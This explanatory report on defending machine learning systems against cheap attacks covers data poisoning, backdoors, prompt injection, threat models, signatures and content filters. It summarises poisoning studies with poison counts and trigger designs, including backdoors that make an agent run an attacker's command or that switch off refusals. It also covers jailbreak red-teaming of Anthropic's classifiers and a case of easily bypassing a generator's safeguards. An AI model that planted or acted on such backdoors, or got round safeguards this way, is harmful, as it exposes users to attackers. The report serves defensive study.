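# Systemic defences against cheap attacks on machine learning systems

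## How machine learning systems are built and where they can be attacked

Machine learning software derives its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that someone has written. A junk-mail filter learns from mail that people have sorted. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour, and an attacker can also target the finished model or the material it reads. Some of these attacks are cheap, meaning that the total money, time, skill and access they require is small compared with what the attacker gains or the victim loses. One response is to use systemic defences, which control how data, models and decisions enter and move through a system, regardless of their content.

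Where such controls can act depends on how a system is built, and few organisations build one from start to finish. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that with generative models, which produce text or images, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers staff questions about leave and travel, summarises mail from suppliers and files expense claims. The company cannot train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one that another firm has released, adapts it and connects it to the company's own documents.

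### From web pages to a working assistant

The work begins when the model's developer collects text, long before the company is involved. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Developers collect this much text by scraping public sources, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the training data.

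*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two ways that some people can gain more influence over training data. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so when the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, whoever buys it controls what later downloaders receive. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so an editor can change a page shortly before a copy is made and get the change into the copy before other editors notice it. Once the text is in the developer's storage, only staff, contractors and intruders can change it.

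Training then adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the collected text well. The developer next trains the model on a smaller, higher-quality dataset of ideal answers that people have written and comparisons in which people pick the better of several answers. Many people may contribute to this dataset, and each can alter a small part of it. Training also relies on code, much of it open source, and someone who changes a library can change the resulting model without touching the data.

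To release the model, the developer packages it by writing the parameters and some supporting files in a form that other computers can load, a step called serialisation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that an attacker can add malicious code to the package at this point, or to a script that runs on installation, and that the code runs when a user loads the file. The developer's engineers can alter the package, and so can anyone who takes over the account used to publish it. A stranger can also upload an altered copy under a similar name, which users may download by mistake.

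The company now fine-tunes the downloaded model, meaning that it trains the model a little further on its own examples, such as several thousand old questions to the personnel office with good answers. The employees who wrote those answers, the contractor who tidied the collection and anyone else with permission to edit the folder can alter them. Fine-tuning starts from parameters that the company did not produce, so a flaw in the downloaded model can carry over into the fine-tuned one. The company then repackages the model on its own build server, where someone could also tamper with the file.

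Once deployed, the model runs on a server. The company writes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and installs software that links the model to the mail and expenses systems. Administrators, the cloud provider and the suppliers of the linking software can change all of this. Ordinary users can only send questions and study the answers, but that is enough access for some attacks.

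Once the assistant is in daily use, still more people can influence it. When an employee asks about hotel limits, a search component finds relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them to the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant is also an agent, meaning software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results into the next call. Some agents also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions for use in later ones. Employees who can edit a shared page, suppliers who can send an email and owners of websites the assistant consults can all add text to the model's input. If the assistant has a memory, text it read in March may still affect an answer in June.

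If the company later retrains the model on staff ratings of its answers, every user can also slightly influence the training data. The NSA's guidance is to apply the same security standards to this feedback as to the original training data.

The harm an attack can do depends on the system around the model. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats the model as one component among many and asks designers to work out how a sudden rise in its error rate would affect the rest of the system. A wrong hotel limit is a nuisance in a chat window, but it costs money in a system that pays claims without a human check.

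### Types of attack

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data or stored data to make a system that uses it misbehave. If a prankster changes the printer's location to the fourth floor in all the old office answers, the fine-tuned assistant may learn to send people there. Stored data can have an effect without any training. The same edit to the staff handbook would reach users as soon as the search component retrieved the page. An attacker who gets hold of the model can change its parameters directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Malicious code in the package is a more conventional problem, since it attacks the computer that loads the file and can leave the model's answers unchanged.

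A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. For example, an assistant with a harmless backdoor might reply in rhyme whenever a question contains the word "marmalade" and answer normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because a common one would spoil the model's normal performance and make users suspicious. To use a backdoor planted through poisoned data, an attacker must control part of the training data and, later, an input that carries the trigger. An attacker who controls the training code or the model's parameters can plant a backdoor without poisoning the data.

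In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the deployed model gives the wrong output, without changing the model itself. Suppose the company uses a small classifier to sort incoming mail into invoices and advertisements. A stationery seller could evade it by wording a brochure so that the classifier labels it an invoice. The changed input often looks normal to a person.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a supplier might add a line to its catalogue asking for every summary to end with a joke about staplers, and a company's AI assistant might include one when an employee asks it to summarise the catalogue. This can happen because the model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's catalogue as text through one channel, with no firm boundary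 between instructions to follow and material to process. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's typing to its database as part of a command. They call prompt injection direct when the system's user supplies the text, and indirect when a third party plants it in a document or web page, as in the catalogue example.

An attacker who can edit the handbook can use it for poisoning, prompt injection or both. Entering a false hotel limit poisons the stored data, while adding a sentence that tells the assistant to approve all hotel claims is a prompt injection.

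### Threat models

Nobody can say whether the assistant is secure without first specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's access, knowledge and goals.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access that an attacker may have: control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to a deployed model, or the outside resources that a model reads while in use. The weakest is query access, which lets the attacker send questions and see answers. Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system; in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing; grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case, and a strict test also assumes that the attacker knows which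 defences are in place. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong output of the attacker's choosing, extract private information, or get around restrictions on the system's use.

Downloading a public model affects how much an attacker can know about the system built from it. The NCSC explains that an attacker who learns which parent model a company used can obtain the same model, develop an attack on a substitute built from it, and then use that attack against the company's version. The more similar the substitute is to the company's version, the better the attack is likely to transfer. A press release that names the parent model could therefore help an attacker who has never had access to the assistant.

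Two threat models for the assistant show how much attackers can differ in access, knowledge and goals. A dishonest supplier can send mail that the assistant will summarise, knows from the press release which model it is built on, and wants an inflated invoice to pass as approved. A marketer with no connection to the company can publish web pages that a developer may scrape, doesn't know who will download the resulting model, and wants assistants everywhere to recommend a certain brand of luggage. Both attacks lead to bad output from the same assistant, but they enter by different routes, so neither a check on incoming mail nor a check on the developer's training data would cover both.

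### Hashes and signatures

Many controls on data and models depend on two tools from cryptography. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest, that serves as a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the file is a single byte or many gigabytes, and IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* notes that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. NIST also expects that, with an approved function, nobody can feasibly construct an input to match a hash specified in advance or find two different inputs with the same hash. So if the developer publishes the hash of its model file, the company can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. This comparison is an integrity check, a test that an item is unchanged since someone recorded it.

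An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash defeats the comparison. A digital signature deals with that case. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature over the file, in practice over its hash. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

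Neither tool checks whether the file was sound to begin with. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that such checks verify data only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication. A dataset that was poisoned before it was signed will therefore still pass.

Signatures are also only as secure as the cryptography they use. In December 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA's guidance had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data in 2025, and a company that plans to rely on signed datasets for years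 has good reason to follow it.

### Where each defence acts

Guidance from the NSA and other agencies divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to operation and monitoring. It lists data supply chain risks at all six stages, malicious changes to data from the collection stage onward, and drift only from deployment onward. The defences are also spread unevenly over the assistant's life.

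| Defence | What it is | Where it acts on the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Surface filter | A check that accepts or rejects an item by looking only at its content, such as its words, pixels or format | On scraped text before training; on questions, supplier mail and retrieved passages before the model reads them; on answers before staff see them |
| Provenance | A record of where an item came from and of what happened to it on the way | On scraped pages, fine-tuning examples, handbook pages and the notes in the assistant's memory |
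| Supply-chain controls | Rules and checks for the datasets, models, code and services that come from other parties | On the downloaded model, its package, the software libraries and the cloud service |
| Audit | A planned examination of data, a model or a process against stated criteria, by someone with defined access | On the fine-tuning examples before training, on the model before deployment, and on the company's procedures at intervals |
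| Drift monitoring | A watch for change over time in the data a system receives or in how it behaves | On questions, retrieved documents, memory and answers, from deployment onward |

The company can run only some of these controls itself. It can log who edits its own handbook, but it cannot reconstruct a record of how the developer scraped the web. For the early stages, it has to rely on attestations, which are signed statements from the developer about how the dataset or model was made. The NSA's guidance advises organisations to ask for such assurances before adopting someone else's model, and to be cautious about using a model that comes without them.

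## What makes an attack cheap and what attacks have cost

News reports about attacks on AI systems often give a price, such as $5 or "under $100". That price usually covers only text and computing time, and the attacker's other costs often determine whether the attack is worth attempting.

### The parts of an attack's cost

An attacker spends money on computing, hosting and text, and spends time preparing the attack and waiting for it to take effect. The wait can last months if the attacker posts a web page and hopes that a developer will train on it. Some attacks require skill, and an attacker who lacks it must hire someone. Every attack requires some access to the data, the model or its inputs. The attacker also risks being caught, and could then lose an account or a contract, or go to prison.

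An attacker who wants a profit should go ahead only if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from succeeding and C is the total cost. C includes the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow.

Suppose the dishonest supplier tries to get the company's assistant to pass an invoice inflated by $2,000, and one attempt in fifty works. Then p × G is $40, and writing the message takes a few minutes, so the attack looks worthwhile. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the company notices and cancels a contract worth $5,000 to the supplier, C rises by $500 and the attack is no longer profitable. A defender can therefore stop a profit-seeking attacker without blocking every attempt, by making the attack's expected cost exceed its expected gain.

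Even when the materials are free, the cost of an attack depends on what access the attacker already has, so a cost estimate means little without a threat model. Suppose someone wants to slip ten bad answers into the collection on which the company fine-tunes its assistant. Typing them costs nothing, but an outsider would have to break into the company's storage or bribe an employee, and either could be expensive and lead to prosecution. An employee who can already edit the folder needs only a few minutes, and the main risk is that an edit log will reveal who did it.

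An attack can also be cheap compared with the victim's loss even if the attacker gains nothing. For example, false medical advice that costs a few dollars to write could injure a patient. The profit condition is hard to apply to attackers who act out of malice or for a political cause, because their gain is difficult to express in money.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The cost of materials for data poisoning depends on how much text the attacker must plant. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption poisoning a large model would require planting an impractical amount of text.

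Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into each of the eight resulting datasets and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

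The poison trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a fairly harmless backdoor. The team compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

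The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison.

In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same training steps.

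Fine-tuning gave a similar result with a more serious backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it switch to German. This backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

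The team summarised the Llama results with a fitted equation:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same points, so these numbers illustrate how weakly success depends on n but should not be used as safety limits. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

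Further training can weaken a backdoor. When the team continued training Pythia on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples cut the success rate to almost zero. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. After the team fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. This last result is a best case, because a real defender usually would not know which behaviour to train against.

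Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors they planted during pretraining were simple and low-stakes. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and they did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour, an agent running an attacker's command on the user's computer, would also survive further training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it. They then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete command-line tasks.

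The backdoor survived, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a word that occurs naturally in file paths, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string an attacker would have to plant. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for one success among many users, but a single attempt would succeed less often. With the file-path trigger, the rate was only 13.1% in the smallest model, so size made the attack more effective.

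Ordinary clean training is therefore not a dependable remedy, but this attack also used far more poison than Souly's 250 documents. One part in a thousand of that dataset is 100 million tokens, over 200 times Souly's amount. Hu and colleagues also tried one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. The largest model still ran the command in some cases.

### The price of false medical articles

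Souly's gibberish cost almost nothing to write. Convincing false statements cost slightly more, and Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. The attack had no trigger, because they wanted the model to give bad medical information to anyone who asked.

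Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines. They used 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5, and harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack also needed little time or skill, as the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours and easily got past the safeguards of the model that wrote them.

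The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by its scores would have had no warning. According to TechSpot, the team tried to repair the models with better prompts and further training on instructions, but neither helped.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between concepts. A language model first breaks each answer into short statements, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". The program looks for a matching link, allowing for synonyms, and flags the answer if it finds none. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes a graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links that software compiled from the medical literature.

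The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. The method depends on the quality of the graph. TechSpot notes that the medical literature includes outdated treatments, and a graph built from it could include them too.

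The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They did not carry out this attack. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison the same percentage of the data, so a dataset 20 times as large needs 20 times as many articles. If success depended on the number of articles instead, the original 2,000 might be enough and the price would stay at $5.

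### Whether the number or the percentage matters

Collecting more clean data protects a developer only if an attack's success depends on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned, rather than the number. The attacker then has to supply more poisoned examples as the clean data grows.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent use a tool without the user noticing, supports the finding by Souly and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by the percentage of poisoned examples showed no steady trend in installation.

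Many other studies report percentages but keep the size of the dataset fixed, so they cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concerns small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, reports both measures. An attack worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the data, and over 90% of the time with 23. The percentages imply a dataset of about 550 examples throughout, so the number and the percentage rose together. The same applies to the lower poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues tried.

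The percentage of training data that is poisoned may matter more for false beliefs than for backdoors. A backdoor's trigger is rare, so little of the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples. A false claim about vaccines, however, is contradicted by every accurate page on the subject, and a larger dataset contains more of those pages.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that the effect of poisoning depends on the percentage of training text that is poisoned, rather than the total amount. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at a given percentage it also trained on 20 times as much poisoned text. Yet before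 any fine-tuning, the bias was roughly the same at every size. This may be because the bias was already near its maximum, which is most likely at the higher percentages, where the result was clearest.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an effect that neither account predicts. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for people with other names or no name. After this training, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it did not.

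Longer training does not explain the change, because the model still never answered in German when the researchers trained it on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. When the researchers held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

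Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation using a simple regression model. Let t be the weight that training gives to the task of continuing a list, and m the weight it gives to the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so training on these alone requires only that t + m = 1. Training also tends towards simpler solutions, which here means putting most of the weight on the task, so the name has little effect in other conversations. A clean example contains the task without the name or any tendency towards German, so it adds the condition t = 0. This leaves m = 1, and the name becomes a trigger.

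Clarke and colleagues found the effect in other settings. With 600 poisoned examples of archaic bird names, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael sounded like those of a person from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. In an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, clean images without the trigger raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. There were exceptions, such as one run of the German experiment in which a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 74% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

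The number of poisoned examples still mattered. When the dataset contained 100 archaic bird names instead of 600 but stayed the same size, the effect almost disappeared. Clean data of the same kind can strengthen the attack, but only once the dataset contains a minimum amount of poison.

This may help explain the results of Souly and colleagues. In their Llama experiments, they paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused. The model therefore always had a contrast to learn from, and more clean data may have added little. *SilentCall* also found that clean examples help keep a backdoor hidden. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

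No single number of poisoned examples is safe for every system. The thresholds in these studies range from about 20 examples to about 1,000, depending on the model, the training method and the behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) found similar variation among different kinds of backdoor. One that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which switched off refusals, worked well in Llama-3.1-8B and poorly in smaller models. Evidence that 250 documents are enough for an attack does not show that fewer are harmless. A small test on a suspicious batch of data can also mislead, because the batch may do nothing until someone mixes it with clean examples.

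### What it costs to get text into training data

Alber and Souly put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish it where a developer's scraper would find it, and it would then have to pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely this is for comments on public websites.

The researchers multiplied the probabilities of three steps, which they measured on stored copies of web pages to avoid interfering with real sites. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it remained after software extracted the plain text from each page. Of the pages that reached this point, 5.5% passed the filters for length, language and quality. The combined probability of passing all three steps is about 0.13%.

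At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts automatically. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, so spam filters and moderators would raise the number of pages needed. Posting on that scale also increases the chance that someone notices. Most of the effort and risk would come from placing the text, which might cost a few dollars to produce.

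Buying lapsed web addresses that a dataset still lists can cost as little as $60. Online advertisements turned out to be useless for planting text because scrapers leave them out of the text they extract from a page. This makes p practically zero, so the attack is not worthwhile at any price.

An attack that succeeds in training may still not benefit the attacker, because a developer's later training can weaken it. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their biased models on clean conversations, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. But Hu's backdoors survived clean training best in the largest model. A marketer who wants assistants everywhere to recommend a brand of luggage therefore has more reason to worry about later training than someone who plants a backdoor.

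### Altered copies of open models

An attacker can download an open model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and publish the result, without touching the developer's training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who controls the training does not need to keep the share of poison low. Unlike an outsider, who has to avoid alerting the model's builder, this attacker can poison all of the data.

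In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep, demonstrated a poisoning attack on an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which draws on a report in The Register, the attack took about an hour and cost under $100. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so these ten examples are hard to compare with the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

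In October, the security firm ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model for even less, under $50, according to slabb in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.

Both prices cover only making the altered model, and the attacker still has to get someone to use it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* stresses that fine-tuning produces a new file with a new hash, so it does not affect anyone whose system accepts only the official release. Getting others to download the copy, by giving it a similar name or hijacking an account, may cost far more than $100, or almost nothing if a company is careless.

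### What real attackers have done

Prices from experiments show which attacks are affordable, but not necessarily which ones attackers choose. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued from three industry case studies that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated algorithms. They urged researchers to include the attacker's costs in their threat models. The profit condition explains the attackers' preference, since they have no reason to pay for an advanced method when a crude one works. Evasion is often cheap because it can require only an ordinary user's access. Its minimum price is the detector's cost floor, which is the price of the cheapest change that alters the verdict.

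The same preference may apply to shared models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security firm JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. An attacker can plant such code without training a model.

Evidence of poisoning outside experiments is scarcer. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) reported no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only weak reassurance, because ordinary testing would probably not reveal a backdoor like the ones in Hu's 4-billion-parameter models. On tests without the trigger, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

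The prices in the table come from experiments and estimates, and none of them is the full cost of a real attack.

| Attack | Price | What the price leaves out | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| False vaccine articles in training data (Alber and colleagues) | $5 for 2,000 articles | Publishing the articles, getting them scraped and passing the developer's filters | January 2025 |
| The same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model (Alber and colleagues) | Under $100 for 40,000 articles (estimate) | The same steps; the estimate also assumes that the percentage of poison matters | January 2025 |
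| Gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | No price given; 250 documents of mostly random text | Access to the training data, and survival through later training | October 2025 |
| Poisoned comments on public websites (Graf and colleagues) | No price given; about 190,000 pages to try for 250 documents | Posting software, accounts, spam filters, moderators and the risk of being caught | July 2026 |
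| Open model altered to write unsafe code (Paxton-Fear, reported by Digital Trends) | Under $100 and about an hour | The researcher's skill, and getting anyone to use the altered copy | July 2026 |
| Backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter open model (ProjectDiscovery, reported by slabb) | Under $50 | Skill, and getting anyone to use the altered copy | October 2026 |

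## What filters that inspect content can and cannot do

Most organisations already run a surface filter, at least for spam email, and it is often the first defence they extend to an AI system. A filter is useful if it makes attacks fail or require more resources, and researchers have measured both effects. The results depend heavily on what the filter examines and how easily an attacker can change that.

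### Telling a surface filter from a systemic defence

A check is a surface filter if it would give the same result for the same content regardless of who sent it or how it arrived. A check is a systemic defence to the extent that it relies on something besides the content.

A spam classifier that scores only the words of a message is a surface filter. A language model that interprets the words far better is still a surface filter if it uses nothing else. Many mail services also consider the sender's history, such as how often recipients have reported the address. This check is a systemic defence, because the same message could get a different verdict if it came from a sender with a worse record.

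A block on newly registered web domains ignores content. It rejects a harmless page on a domain registered yesterday and accepts the same page on a ten-year-old domain. This makes it a systemic defence, though a crude one, since an attacker can wait or buy an older domain. Waiting still delays the attack. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, class a domain's age among the features that take weeks or months to change.

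Removing duplicates is harder to classify, because whether a page is removed depends on the other pages in the collection. The program still compares only words and ignores who supplied them, so it is a surface filter. It would stop someone from adding thousands of copies of one comment to a training set, but a language model can reword each copy for almost nothing. A limit on how many pages any one website may contribute has a similar purpose but is a systemic defence.

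A fact-checker that checks items against an outside database, like the knowledge-graph check that Alber and colleagues built, uses information that is not in the item. But that information is about the item's subject, not its origin, so a false sentence gets the same verdict whoever wrote it. The fact-checker is therefore a surface filter too, although rewording alone should not defeat it. It also creates a new target, since anyone who can edit the database can change the verdicts.

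### How much filters raise the cost of an attack

A company can install a filter today without anyone else's cooperation and update it without retraining the model. The filter can stop a bad item before it reaches the model or a bad answer before it reaches a user. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so a filter that recognises only familiar attacks may still stop most attempts.

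The best measurements of these filters concern jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most forbidden requests in a subject, such as biological weapons. Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models trained on artificial examples that Anthropic generates from written rules about what to allow and block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

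In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three newer ones by inviting people to attack each. The attackers had to find one method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

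| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, with a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
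| A probe, with a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The oldest design checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless without the question. Checking the two together fixed much of this problem but increased computation by half. The next design reduced computation by sending only about 10% of exchanges to the stronger classifier.

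The last design starts with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then based its verdict on a weighted sum:

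final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe examines the model's internal state, but that state depends on the conversation. The same conversation with a different user would get the same score, so by the test above the probe is still a surface filter.

Attackers found four ways to get answers to all eight questions under the oldest design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one for the second design, after 100 hours. Nobody found one for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

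The counts are too small to rank the newer designs, and the improvement on the oldest design is also uncertain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three to four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded models also differed, as did the questions and rewards in some rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

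Evading a filter can also reduce what the attacker gains. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 hard science questions in the forms that two evasion methods required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. In the profit condition p × G > C, the filter lowered G as well as raising C. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

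Government testers have seen a similar rise in the effort needed to jailbreak models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes attacks on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak to one model. The other took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. These times reflect all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so the increase cannot be attributed to filters alone.

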